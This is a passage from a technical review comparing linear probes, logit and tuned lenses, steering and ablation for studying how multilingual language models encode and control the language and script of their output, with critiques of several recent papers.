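| Gemma3-12B | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Translation quality stayed about the same or improved slightly. A gate trained without adjusting for norms reduced Qwen3-8B's Latin errors only to 6.2%. The gate also blocked some legitimate uses of English. On texts whose reference translations contain Latin letters, it allowed 86.7% of the English that human annotators judged appropriate in Qwen3-8B's output. The share of that model's translations with any Latin letters fell from 46.3% to 25.9%, while 38.4% of the reference translations contain them.

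The gate's training targets come from the model's own adjusted predictions, so it learns to predict which groups the model's candidate tokens will belong to. Its success therefore does not show that it detects what the user requested. If a model ignored a request for Hindi and all its candidates were English, the training target would be to allow Latin. Agreement between the gate and the output distribution comes partly from this training method, so the gate cannot serve as an independent check on a probe.

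The gate is also too coarse to identify most requests, since it places Hindi, Arabic and Thai in one group and English, Spanish and romanized Hindi in another. Because it always allows the group of the last word, it cannot stop the model from continuing in Latin letters once it has started. It addresses stray words in replies that are mostly in the right language.

### A gate for useful switches

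Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, trained a gate for a different purpose, to predict when switching languages would help a model solve a problem. They studied QwQ-32B-Preview, which mixed languages in its answers to 77.4% of Chinese mathematics problems but only 0.6% of English ones. Preventing it from using English on the Chinese version of a 500-problem test lowered its accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. The same restriction improved accuracy on questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction may itself lower accuracy by interfering with generation.

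They labeled each possible switch by generating the rest of the solution with and without it. A switch was beneficial if only the switched version reached the right answer, harmful if only the unswitched version did, and neutral otherwise. They then trained a three-layer neural network on the hidden activations and three extra features, including the entropy of the model's predicted distribution over languages. This entropy is highest when the languages are equally likely, which makes the margin between them zero. Using the network to block harmful switches and force beneficial ones raised accuracy by 1.62 points on the first test and 2.92 on the second, with standard deviations of 1.01 and 2.12 over five random splits of the problems.

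This network also uses information from the output distribution, and its label is neither the requested nor the produced language. A hidden state could indicate that switching to English would help even though the user asked for Chinese. In reasoning models, a wrong-language token does not necessarily mean the model failed to encode the request, so the researcher should score the reasoning and the final answer separately. The experiments cover only mathematics in Chinese and English.

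### A Hindi sentence before an English question

In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) report failures that would suit a comparison between a probe and the output. They asked five models 500 English trivia questions, each preceded by an irrelevant sentence in another language that told the model to ignore it. With a Hindi sentence, 58.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies contained at least one Devanagari character, compared with at most 1.2% for each of the other four models. With a Chinese sentence, none of Llama-3.1-8B's replies contained Chinese characters.

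The researchers used greedy decoding, so at some point in each of these replies a token leading to Devanagari was the most probable one. The tokenizer alone cannot explain the switches, because Llama-3.2-3B has the same one and switched in only 1.2% of cases. Marwah and colleagues suggest that the larger model is better at generating Hindi and cannot suppress it, but they did not examine hidden states. The larger model might equally have treated the Hindi sentence as a sign of the user's preferred language.

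Of the 148 switched replies to questions that the model had previously answered correctly, 120 were still correct but written in Devanagari, such as "Colombia" or "Oregon" spelled in Hindi letters. An automatic comparison with the English answers had counted these 120 as errors. Short replies like these are also hard to label, because a place name in Devanagari has clearly changed script but may not show whether its language is Hindi or English.

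A probe trained on explicit requests could help distinguish the explanations. If it gave "English" on these prompts, the hidden states would probably still encode English as the output language. If it gave "Hindi", either the encoded output language had changed to Hindi or the probe was detecting the Hindi sentence. Prompts that contain a Hindi sentence but do not lead to a switch would provide a control. The five models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

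### A procedure for the comparison

For each test prompt in the grid of inputs and requests, the researcher stores the probe's score at the last prompt token, the full output distribution at the same position, the greedy reply and perhaps 20 sampled replies. The full distribution is needed because a list of only the top few tokens would omit part of each script's probability mass. The probe can come from any layer, but the margin should come from the final one, since predictions from intermediate layers raise additional problems.

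The next step is to calibrate the probe. Among prompts for which it gives Hindi a probability of about 0.8, about 80% should be requests for Hindi. If the probabilities are too extreme, the researcher can divide all the scores by a constant chosen on the validation questions. This doesn't change the classifications. Even a calibrated probe may not match the script mass, because the probe estimates what the user requested, while the mass describes what the model will write next. If a model complies with only 58% of requests, as LLaMA3.1-8B did on *Marco-Bench-MIF*, a perfect probe would give the requested language probabilities near 1, while the mass of the requested script might average closer to 0.58.

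Rank correlation avoids this difference in scale. It measures whether prompts with higher probe scores for Devanagari also tend to have higher script margins. The researcher should calculate it separately for each combination of input and request, as a small example shows:

| Request | Probe scores | Script margins |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi in Devanagari | 4, 5, 6 | 3, 2, 1 |
| English | −6, −5, −4 | −1, −2, −3 |

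Across all six prompts, the rank correlation is 0.54. Within each request it is −1, so a stronger probe reading goes with a weaker tendency to write in Devanagari. The overall correlation is positive only because both measures separate the two requests. A high correlation within each request would be better evidence that the probe and the unembedding depend on the same variation in the hidden states.

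The researcher then compares the probe's classification with the first token that contains a letter, in both the greedy reply and the sampled ones. Raw agreement can be misleading because, if a model complies with 90% of requests, always predicting compliance would be right 90% of the time. The researcher should therefore also report agreement on the failures alone.

The final comparison is between the probe and the whole reply. It is best to choose the measure in advance and to separate replies entirely in the wrong language from those with only a stray word in it. A probe at the last prompt token may predict the first kind, but it is unlikely to predict a random slip 300 tokens later. Applying the probe again just before the slip would show whether its reading had changed, although by then it may only be detecting the language of the text so far.

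The researcher can also classify each prompt by whether the probe's reading and the model's output are right. In the table below, a reading is right if it matches the request, and an output is right if the whole reply is in the requested language and script. Each combination has several possible explanations, and choosing among them usually requires intervening on the hidden states.

| Probe's reading | Model's output | Compatible with |
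|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model uses the information that the probe reads. Or the probe detects a clue such as the word "Hindi", while the model relies on other information. |
| Right | Wrong | The hidden state encodes the request, but later layers, token norms or random sampling favour another language. Or the probe reads a trace of the request that the model does not use. |
| Wrong | Right | The request is encoded in a nonlinear form, in another layer or at an earlier token that later layers can still draw on. Or the probe has learned a shortcut that fails on this prompt. |
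| Wrong | Wrong | The model has misinterpreted the request, and the probe reflects this. Or the probe tracks the coming reply instead of the request, or both follow the same misleading clue, such as the input language. |

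## Comparing the probe with intermediate predictions over the vocabulary

The script margin comes from the model's final layer, but researchers often apply a probe much earlier. To compare the probe with predictions over the vocabulary at the same layer, they have to turn that layer's hidden state into next-token probabilities, usually with the logit lens or the tuned lens. The two lenses can disagree with each other and with a probe, even on the same hidden state.

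### How the two lenses work

Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so the model's final logits are

logits = *U* · norm(*h*ₗ + *r*ₗ).

Here *h*ₗ is the hidden state after layer *l*, *r*ₗ is the sum of everything the later layers add, *U* is the unembedding and norm is the normalisation before it. The logit lens leaves out *r*ₗ:

logit lens = *U* · norm(*h*ₗ)

The method needs no training, and at the last layer, where *r*ₗ is zero, it reproduces the model's own output distribution.

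At earlier layers, leaving out *r*ₗ can distort the result. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out that later layers may add a large amount that is similar for every prompt, and that different layers may represent the same feature differently. They compared the average probability that the lens and the model gave each token over many texts. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, whereas the averages for two Pythia models, one about 75 times larger than the other, differed by 0.0068 bits. These results don't directly concern language, but if the bias at some layer favours common English tokens, the lens will tend to show English there regardless of the language requested.

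The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced to correct these problems, first transforms the hidden state with a matrix *A*ₗ and a vector *b*ₗ:

tuned lens = *U* · norm(*A*ₗ*h*ₗ + *b*ₗ)

Each layer has its own *A*ₗ and *b*ₗ. Training adjusts them to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones, while the model stays frozen. The lens therefore learns from the model's output, whereas a probe for the requested language learns from labels the researcher supplies. In Belrose and colleagues' tests, the tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better. *Indic-TunedLens* (2026) applies the same training objective to Indian languages.

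### From token probabilities to a score per language

If the correct answer is known in every language, the researcher can add up, for each language, the probabilities of all tokens that could begin it. Suppose a prompt asks for the Hindi word for "flower", and at some layer the tokens that could begin Hindi "फूल" have a total probability of 1%, those for English "flower" 3% and those for French "fleur" 1%. Rescaled to add up to 100%, the scores are 20%, 60% and 20%. The researcher should report the original sums too, because English's 60% is a share of only 5% of the total probability. A token such as "fl" could begin both "flower" and "fleur", so it would count towards both languages.

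Open-ended prompts have no fixed answer to look for, so *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* generates a short continuation from the intermediate hidden state and runs a language identification program on it. *LinguaMap* takes the most probable token at each position of the reply, joins the tokens into words, estimates each word's language and averages the results. The average ignores how probable each token was, so a top token with a probability of 3% counts as much as one with 90%.

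Shared characters cause further errors. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports only whether tokens are English, because many characters occur in both Japanese and Chinese. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Japanese words gained probability in layers 20 to 27 when Aya-23-8B translated from English into Chinese. The paper attributes this to the relationship between Japanese and Chinese, but some of the Japanese words may begin with a character that Chinese also uses, even though the dataset was designed to limit such overlaps.

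Lens scores vary with the requested language. Across the same paper's 54 translation tasks, the output language significantly affected the scores of 12 of the 13 languages, while the input language significantly affected the scores of 7.

### When the probe gives Hindi and the lens gives English

A probe tests whether a hidden state resembles those from one class of prompts, and a lens shows which words the unembedding would produce from that state. An imagined layer with three coordinates shows how their results can differ. The prompt is "Answer in Hindi: what is the opposite of hot?" and the correct answer is "ठंडा" (cold).

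In a three-dimensional example, the hidden state is (2, 3, 0). The first coordinate is positive if the user requested Hindi and negative if the user requested English. The second is the logit of the English token "cold", and the third is the logit of "ठंडा". A probe that uses only the first coordinate gives Hindi a probability of σ(2) = 88%. If we ignore normalisation and all other tokens, the logit lens gives "cold" a probability of σ(3 − 0) = 95%.

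Both readings are correct. The hidden state contains the request for Hindi, but no layer has yet used it to select a Hindi word. Suppose a later layer multiplies the first coordinate by three and adds the result to the third. The state becomes (2, 3, 6), and "ठंडा" has a probability of 95%. If the user had requested English, the state before this update would have been (−2, 3, 0). The lens would have given the same reading, but the probe would have given English.

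The lens could show "cold" even if the model doesn't first compose an English answer. The second coordinate might represent coldness in every language and happen to align with the English token's row of the unembedding.

### A geometric probe and two lenses on the same states

*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* compares a geometric probe with both lenses in up to 12 models and 27 languages. The probe is a Gaussian mixture model. For each layer, the researchers fitted one normal distribution per language to hidden states from at most 100 prompts in that language. The probability of language *k* for a new hidden state *h* is

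*q*(*k*) = N(*h*; *μ*ₖ, Σₖ) / Σⱼ N(*h*; *μ*ⱼ, Σⱼ),

where N is the density of a normal distribution with mean *μ*ₖ and covariance Σₖ, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the languages. Because each language has its own covariance, the boundary between two languages is generally curved, so this is not a linear probe. The model also treats coordinates as independent within each language. If they are correlated, it counts the same evidence more than once, which can push its probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

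The paper uses four metrics. Suppose that for a Hindi prompt the probe gives Hindi 0.7, French 0.2 and English 0.1, while a lens gives them 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6:

| Metric | What it measures | Probe | Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | How widely the probability is spread | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Dominance | The highest probability of any language | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Pivot rate | How often the top language differs from the task's language | 0 | 1 |
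| Agreement | How often both methods have the same top language | 0 | 0 |

The researchers used only the lenses for translation prompts with known answers. The logit lens showed little language signal in early layers. In later layers, Llama-2-7B gave English words a fairly high probability even when English was neither the source nor the target language. This tendency was weaker in Aya-23-8B and weaker still in Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three.

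They then compared all the methods on 882 questions in ten non-English languages. The logit lens gave English much more probability than the geometric probe did, especially between halfway and three-quarters of the way through the network. The gap was largest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1. Like the probe, the tuned lens gave more probability to the language of the question. Instruction-tuned models were not consistently more biased towards English than their base versions.

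In Llama-2 and Aya-23, the probe's dominance fell sharply near the first layers and recovered in later ones, while the lens readings generally changed much deeper in the network. In OLMo-2, the probe's dominance stayed high at almost every layer. The subject of the questions made little difference, but adding candidate languages lowered dominance and raised the pivot rate because the probability was split among more languages.

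In Apertus, the average probabilities from the probe and the lens were fairly similar. But a separate analysis of ten training checkpoints found that the two methods rarely ranked the same language first, and that agreement was especially low in Apertus. The results may differ because the two analyses used different texts and numbers of languages. Averages can also hide disagreement, so agreement on individual prompts is the better test. For example, if the probe ranks Hindi first for one Hindi prompt and Marathi first for another, while the lens does the reverse, both rank Hindi first half the time but never agree.

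The findings apply only indirectly to a linear probe of the requested language, because the mixture model learned from the input language and the researchers read the question prompts around their midpoint, before a request at the end could have any effect. The paper also acknowledges that there is no ground truth for a model's internal language, so it cannot establish which method is right.

Interventions can provide evidence that the probe and the intermediate predictions do not. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, copied hidden states from prompts for translation into English into prompts for translation into other languages. In a 34-layer Gemma model, copying began to switch the output to English at about layer 15 or 16, even when the copied state came from an unrelated sentence. The content of the sentence began to transfer only at layer 17, and the choice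 of a particular non-English language was settled at about layer 24. They conclude that the middle layers carry a default English signal. But each copied state came from a prompt ending in "English:", so it could have carried the request for English instead of a default.

### Whether the tuned lens imports the final answer

In the imagined layer, the tuned lens would probably show Hindi. If its training data included requests for both languages, it would best reproduce the final output by adding three times the first coordinate to the third. It would then give "ठंडा" a probability of 95% before any layer of the model had made that conversion. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) avoided the tuned lens because they wanted to observe intermediate forms that such training might hide. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* likewise warns that its tuned lenses may partly replace intermediate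 evidence with the final language.

The tuned lens receives only the hidden state at one layer, so it could not distinguish requests for Hindi from requests for English if that state contained no information about the requested language. However, the lens can itself learn to map information about the request to a Hindi word. A Hindi prediction from the tuned lens is therefore good evidence that the final language is predictable from that layer, but weak evidence that the layer already represents Hindi words.

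Like a probe, the tuned lens can rely on information that the model does not use. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by finding the directions that most affected the tuned lens and removing them from the model's hidden states. These directions also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output. Belrose and colleagues did not test language requests, where the result could differ.

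The text used to train a tuned lens can also bias its predictions towards the input language. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* trains its tuned lenses on web pages in 27 languages. On a typical web page, the next word is in the same language as the previous ones, so the lens can learn to predict words in the language of the input. Given a request to translate French into Hindi, such a lens might favour French. The paper's translation results pool the source and target languages, so they cannot show whether this happened. A researcher comparing a tuned lens with a probe for the requested language should train the lens partly on prompts that request a different language from that of the input.

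### A right answer in the wrong language

*LinguaMap* distinguishes correct answers in the wrong language from wrong answers in the correct language, two failures that a single score would combine. Qwen-3-32B mostly had the first problem. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, it answered in the expected language 45% of the time and correctly 52% of the time when the entire prompt was in one language. When the instructions were in English and the question was in another language, it answered in the question's language 8% of the time, but its accuracy rose to 61%. BLOOM-7.1B often had the second problem. On a reading comprehension test with single-language prompts, it used the right language 98% of the time but scored 4 out of 100 for its answers.

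The paper then applies the logit lens to each layer while the models write their replies. In Qwen-3-32B, English dominated until about layer 55 of 64, after which the expected language gained probability. With English instructions, this late gain did not occur. This is unsurprising because the model replied mostly in English, and the lens must match the actual output at the last layer. The result does not show whether the hidden states encoded the expected language before the reply began.

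In BLOOM, the lens showed high probabilities for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese in the first ten layers when the prompt was in one of those languages. The paper treats this as a sign of language-specific processing, but Belrose and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. In more than half of BLOOM's layers, they found that the logit lens's top prediction was often the current input token. If the model has just written a Hindi word, the lens may be returning that word instead of a prediction for the next one.

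Based on the late rise in the expected language, the paper proposes to improve language control by training only the last layers. The researchers trained Qwen-3-32B's last two layers and BLOOM's last layer, using 2,000 examples from five business subjects. The table shows Qwen-3-32B's results on the other MMLU subjects, with English instructions and questions in other languages:

| Layers trained | Replies in the question's language | Correct answers |
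|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 60.5% |
| All | 99.9% | 78.8% |
| Last two | 99.6% | 74.4% |
| Random selection | 98.3% | 1.7% |

Training only the last two layers worked almost as well as training the whole model and changed about 1.5 billion of its 32 billion parameters, which makes it a practical way to fix one kind of language confusion. BLOOM's last layer has about 7% of its parameters, more than the 3–5% the paper gives for its method.

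This result is weaker evidence that models control language in their last layers. Training a random selection of layers also produced replies in the question's language 98.3% of the time on this test, though only 54% of the time on a set of mathematics problems. The collapse in accuracy suggests that this training damaged the model, so the comparison provides little evidence about which layers originally selected the language. The correct output language in the training examples also always matched the question's, so the last layers could have learned to follow the language of the question without using any separate request.

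### Latin letters before native script

The logit lens and a probe can also give different results for script. Saji and colleagues had Llama-2 7B translate the French word "porte" (door) into Hindi, where the answer is "दरवाज़ा", or "darwaza" in Latin letters. Between layers 20 and 29, the lens intermittently showed pieces of the Latin spelling, such as "aza", before the Devanagari form appeared, a pattern they call latent romanization.

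To measure it, they romanized each correct answer and listed the tokens that could form part of it. At each layer, they counted how often at least one of these tokens had a probability above 0.1. In Gemma-2 9B, they found romanized tokens in the last ten layers for Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian, but not for Chinese. When they asked the model to write the answer in Latin letters, the target word appeared one or two layers earlier than in native script.

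Gurgurov and colleagues extended the measurement to transliteration, which changes a word's script but not its language. When Llama-2-13B rewrote the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the middle and upper layers showed "ka", "adu" and "va", parts of the romanized word "kaduva", although neither the input nor the output was in Latin script. They found romanized tokens more often than Saji and colleagues had for translating a word, repeating it or filling in a missing one. This is plausible because transliteration depends on how a word sounds, which Latin spelling can represent.

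Gurgurov and colleagues propose that models use Latin script as a bridge to other scripts, but they treat the lens results as evidence of what can be decoded, not of what causes the output. The lens may also make Latin forms easier to find. Where a tokenizer splits Devanagari characters into bytes, a partly formed Devanagari word can appear as meaningless fragments, while a piece of a Latin word remains readable. In addition, Saji and colleagues accepted any substring of the romanized answer as a match in the middle of a word, including very short ones that could match by chance. Counting matches with the romanization of an unrelated word would show how often this happens.

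A layer that shows "ka" can still contain a request for Devanagari, just as the imagined layer showed "cold" while containing a request for Hindi. But such conflicts should be uncommon at the last prompt token in translation. In Gemma-2 9B, romanized tokens passed the threshold at most about 1% of the time when the model was about to write the first token of a word, compared with up to about 20% in most languages when it was about to write the last token.

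## Testing whether the decoded direction controls the output

Probes and lenses only read hidden states, so testing whether a language direction controls the output requires changing the hidden states and seeing what the model then writes. Steering tests whether the direction is sufficient, for example by adding the Hindi direction when the user asked for English and checking whether the model writes Hindi. Ablation tests whether the direction is necessary, by removing it when the user asked for Hindi and checking whether the model stops writing Hindi. Patching tests which layer, position or component carries the choice of language.

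Adding a direction to the hidden states can change the output language even when removing it does not. This would happen, for example, if the model encoded a request for Hindi along two directions and either was enough to produce Hindi, because removing one would leave the other in place.

### Steering along a language axis

Srivastav steers by adding a multiple of his language axis to the hidden states of a single layer:

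*h*′ = *h* + *α*Δ*d*

Here *d* is the axis, a vector of length 1, Δ is the difference between the two languages' averages along it, and *α* is the strength. If English text averages −2 on the axis and Chinese text averages 3, then Δ is 5, and an *α* of 1 moves a typical English state to the Chinese average. An *α* of 5 moves it to 23, far outside the usual range. Strengths above 1 may still be reasonable, because the axis covers only part of the difference between the languages.

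The prompts were sentences from FLORES-200, a collection of translated texts. Without steering, Qwen 3.5-2B's replies to the English sentences contained no Chinese characters. Steering with an *α* of 5 at layer 18 raised the share of Chinese characters to 99.4%. For the Chinese sentences, steering the other way at the same layer and strength reduced the share from 89.0% to 0.1%.

English and Spanish gave similar results even though they share a script. Steering at layer 17 raised the probability of Spanish, as measured by a language identification program, to 1.000. Steering worked best at layers 17 to 23 for English to Chinese, layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21 for English to Spanish, and layers 12 to 17 for Spanish to English. In Llama-3.2-1B, steering could switch the output from English to Chinese as early as layers 4 to 6 of 16. The layer that works for one model and language pair therefore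 doesn't reliably predict which layer will work for another.

### Random directions, repetition and meaning

A large enough change to a hidden state might disrupt the output whatever its direction. To control for this, Srivastav replaced the axis with a random vector *r* of length 1 and kept the size of the change the same:

*h*′ = *h* + |*α*Δ|*r*

At layer 18 with an *α* of 5, random directions produced only 2.7% Chinese characters from English prompts, and output from Chinese prompts was still 86.6% Chinese characters. In the late layers of Llama-3.2-1B, however, random directions caused some drift between languages, so steering results there may partly reflect a general sensitivity to perturbation.

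Random directions are a fairly weak control. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the axis is typically about 1/√2048 ≈ 0.02 in magnitude, and the model may barely respond to most random directions. A stricter control would be a vector of the same length that separates real categories, such as questions and statements or English and Spanish. If the English-to-Spanish direction also made the model write Chinese, the effect would not be specific to the target language.

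The researcher also has to check for repetition, because output that repeats one Chinese word 50 times is still 100% Chinese characters. Srivastav counted repeated word sequences and found that steering the final layer of either model often led to repetitive loops. The repetition also depends on the steering strength *α*. At Qwen's final layer, layer 24, an *α* of 0.5 gave 98.1% Chinese characters with a repetition rate of 0.036, slightly lower than the 0.043 of a recommended setting at layer 17.

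Neither measure shows whether steering changes a reply's meaning. For one Chinese prompt about Bob Dylan's 2016 Nobel Prize, the unsteered reply confirmed in Chinese that he had won it. After steering at layer 18, the model wrote in fluent English that Dylan had never won the prize, and after steering at layer 20, it denied that the committee had announced his win. Comparing steered replies with the model's normal replies in the target language would show how often steering changes the content as well as the language.

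### Steering with and without a request

Srivastav fitted the axis to sentences in the two languages, not to requests to use those languages. Adding the axis may make the model process the preceding text as if it were Chinese and then continue in Chinese, as it does after a Chinese prompt. The results are good evidence that the axis can change the output language, but they don't show that a request such as "Answer in Chinese" changes the language through this axis.

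In *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Lopo, Habibi and colleagues (2025) tested steering on prompts that do request a language. They took English prompts that ask for replies in other languages from Marchisio and colleagues' benchmark, and added a vector for the requested language to a middle layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The benchmark's main score, which combines the pass rates for lines and words, rose from 29.4 to 78.9. Giving the model five examples instead raised it only to 56.8. In the instruction-tuned version, steering raised the score from 63.0 to 81.5.

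The vector and the request were for the same language, so the experiment shows that steering can help a model comply with a request, but not that it can override one. The vector also came from ordinary sentences. For a more direct test, a researcher could compute a direction from prompts that differ only in the requested language, then add the Hindi direction to prompts that ask for English.

The steered text was often poor. In a separate test of 30 replies per language direction, native speakers rated replies steered from English to Indonesian 2.77 out of 5 for naturalness and 2.00 for correctness. Replies steered from English to Thai scored about 1.1 on both. When a user asked in Indonesian for an email to a lawyer about a red-light ticket, the model switched to English but wrote about a speech and two candidates. The model's small size probably explains much of this, as its unsteered Indonesian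 and Thai replies also scored below 2 on both measures.

### Steering script

Gurgurov and colleagues added a difference-of-means direction to every layer of Llama-3.1-8B at once to change script within a language. On 70 prompts not used to build the directions, a moderate strength switched most replies from Devanagari to Latin letters and vice versa. Switching to Devanagari needed less strength and was more reliable. In one example, the model answered a Devanagari question about time management with advice in romanized Hindi. Because all layers were steered at once, the experiment doesn't show which of them matter.

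*Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration* uses the same approach in Whisper, adding a script vector to the current position in every decoder layer at each step of the transcription. Speech recognition makes the meaning easier to check because the recording determines what the transcript should contain. For Serbian in Latin letters, the average similarity between the large-v2 model's output and the correct transcript was 0.81 by default, 0.95 when the decoder received a sample of Latin text, and 0.96 with steering. In the smallest model, a Cyrillic sample hardly increased the use of Cyrillic, but steering increased it considerably.

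A vector built from Serbian could also romanize other languages. The similarity to reference transcripts was 69% for Hindi and 67% for Russian, and Italian in Cyrillic reached 43%. These figures measure matching characters, not the share of successful transcripts. They also penalise some reasonable spellings, because the references follow fixed rules while Whisper often spelled words as they sound. For example, Whisper correctly wrote the Japanese topic particle は as "wa", where the reference had "ha".

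### Why a good probe can steer badly

*CLaS-Bench* compares eight ways of controlling the output language of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It scores each by the harmonic mean of the share of replies in the target language and the replies' relevance, which another language model rates.

| Method | Average score in 32 languages |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 84.5 |
| Language-specific neurons | 80.1 |
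| Written instruction in English | 67.7 |
| Written instruction in the target language | 67.3 |
| Weights of a linear probe | 48.6 |
| Difference of means in a sparse autoencoder | 42.3 |
| Fisher's discriminant | 23.6 |
| Principal components | 15.1 |

The neuron method changes units that are active mainly in one language, and a sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a hidden state into features. The probes classified languages with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards, but steering with their weights was unreliable. The weights scored 95.7 for English, almost the same as the difference of means. They scored only 13.4 for Hindi and 9.0 for Greek, while the difference of means scored 90.5 and 88.4.

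Classification and steering depend on different properties of a vector. If *M* is the script margin and *g* is its gradient, the vector of rates at which *M* changes with each coordinate of the hidden state, a small step along a direction *v* changes the margin by about

Δ*M* ≈ *α*(*g* · *v*).

Training a probe doesn't use *g*. The probe's weights depend on how the two classes differ and on how the coordinates vary within each class. In the earlier two-coordinate example, Hindi and English requests differed only in the first coordinate, but Fisher's discriminant had weights of (5.6, −4.4) because the second coordinate helped cancel noise. Steering one unit along this direction raises the first coordinate by 0.78 and lowers the second by 0.62. If the second coordinate represents something like prompt length, much of the change is unrelated to language. In thousands of dimensions, the weights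 that cancel noise could make up most of the vector.

Some of the differences in the table have other causes. The difference of means used 10 million tokens per language and subtracted the average of the specific source language, while each probe used 100,000 samples per class and contrasted the target with a mixture of other languages. The low score for principal components is weak evidence about Srivastav's axis, because he applied the analysis to two languages together, so a component could capture the difference between them. *CLaS-Bench* applies it within one language after subtracting that language's average, which removes most of the information that distinguishes the language from others.

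Lopo and colleagues also used Fisher's method but avoided its usual weakness. They used the discriminant to find a subspace that separates languages, averaged each language's hidden states within it, and converted the averages back to the original coordinates. Apart from some components they set to zero, this amounts to keeping only the part of the difference of means that lies inside the subspace. Their success is therefore compatible with the low score of the discriminant's own weights.

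Even the difference of means was not enough for every language. It did better than both kinds of written instruction in 26 of the 32 languages, but in Maltese it scored only 15.6, compared with 68.7 for an instruction in English. The model can evidently write Maltese, so the instruction must provide something that the direction does not.

### Overwriting a few hundred coordinates

Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions*, changed individual coordinates instead of adding a vector. In one version, they selected the 400 coordinates in the final layer whose averages differed most between English and the target language. They then overwrote these coordinates at an earlier layer with the target language's averages, multiplied by a constant. The prompts asked for a translation into "a target language" without naming one.

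The new method produced translations in the intended language 93% of the time in Llama-2-7B and 96% in Llama-2-13B, averaged over five languages. Two neuron-based methods achieved between 47% and 72%. The new method was less effective in Aya-23-8B, where it averaged 62% and reached only 23% for Chinese.

The prompts didn't name a language, so the intervention wasn't tested against a conflicting request. The experiments also lack a comparison with 400 random coordinates. Some of the selected coordinates were probably not specific to one language, since the Chinese and Japanese sets shared 193 coordinates and the French and Japanese sets shared 88. Two random sets of 400 from 4,096 coordinates would share about 39.

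Zhong and colleagues measured translation quality by overlap with reference translations, and found that quality tended to fall as they strengthened the intervention. In one case, a stronger intervention still produced fluent Chinese but translated the "chain" in "chain store" literally. They scored quality only for translations in the right language, so the scores for different methods come from different sets of sentences.

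### Removing the direction

To remove his axis, Srivastav subtracts each hidden state's component along it:

*h*′ = *h* − ((*h* − *μ*) · *d*)*d*

Here *μ* is the mean of the English and Chinese calibration data. This ablation moves every state to the same position on the axis, halfway between the two languages, and leaves its other components unchanged.

Removing the axis from early or middle layers of Qwen left the share of Chinese characters at 89.0%, while removing it from layer 24 reduced the share to 17.6%. Removing the axis from the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B reduced the share from 93.4% to 26%. Srivastav concludes that late layers determine the output language and that the models default to English when the signal for Chinese is missing.

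But ablation may have failed in earlier layers because the edit was too small, not because the model doesn't use the axis there. Ablation moves a typical Chinese state to the midpoint, half the distance to English, so on average it is the same as steering towards English with an *α* of 0.5. At layer 24, that strength was enough to turn English replies into Chinese, so we would expect it to have a large effect in the other direction too. In layers 17 to 20, the successful steering examples used an *α* of 2 or 3.

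Layer 24 is also followed only by normalisation and the unembedding, so a change there alters the token scores almost directly. The result shows that the axis affects which tokens the model can produce at the end, but earlier layers may already have determined that the reply would be in Chinese. Steering at layer 24 can cause repetitive loops, so ablated replies with fewer Chinese characters aren't necessarily fluent English and need the same checks for repetition and meaning as the steered ones. A suitable control is to remove another direction along which the hidden states vary about as much, since removing a random direction usually changes them very little.

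The midpoint in the formula matters too. Suppose English averages 2 along some direction and Hindi averages 6. Subtracting the whole component, without first subtracting *μ*, moves both to 0 instead of to the midpoint, 4. Since 0 is on the English side of the midpoint, if the model then switches to English, the edit may have pushed it toward English.

Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025), in *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, use a formula without *μ*:

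*h*′ = *h* − *s*(*h* · *v*)*v*

Setting *s* = 1 removes the component along *v*, and a negative *s* amplifies it. They took 1,000 passages from English talks, translated the second half of each into another language and tried to restore the next-token distribution of the all-English version. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best values of *s* were −2.9 for Chinese, −2.2 for Russian and −1.4 for Spanish, so amplifying the component helped more than removing it. For Hindi, the best value was 0, so no strength they tried improved on the unmodified model. Yet a classifier using only this direction distinguished English from Hindi with 98% accuracy.

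The Hindi result clearly shows that a direction can decode a language without giving useful control over it, at least through this edit. It is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the direction, because the edit multiplied the component instead of moving it from the Hindi average to the English one. Adding the difference between the two averages would have been a more direct test.

### Training a new probe after removal

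If ablation has no effect on the output, the next step is to train a new probe on the edited hidden states to check whether the language is still easy to decode from other directions. The old probe can't test this because ablation removes the direction it relies on.

In the two-coordinate example, Fisher's discriminant identifies the request 95% of the time, but after removing its direction, a new linear probe still reaches 68%. Removing the difference of means instead leaves only the second coordinate, where the two classes are identical, and the new probe falls to 50%. Removing the more accurate probe's direction therefore leaves more information that a linear probe can use. With two classes, removing the difference of means makes their averages equal, so a linear probe trained by softmax regression on the same data can do no better than guessing. A nonlinear probe might still identify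 the request, and so might the model's later layers, which are also nonlinear.

The removal test goes back to amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021 and applied to BERT, an earlier language model. They trained a linear classifier for a property such as part of speech, removed the directions it used from the hidden states, and repeated this until new classifiers could no longer find the property. They then measured how much worse the model predicted missing words, and compared this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. How well a probe decoded a property did not predict how much removing that property affected the model. Researchers now call this kind of removal "concept erasure".

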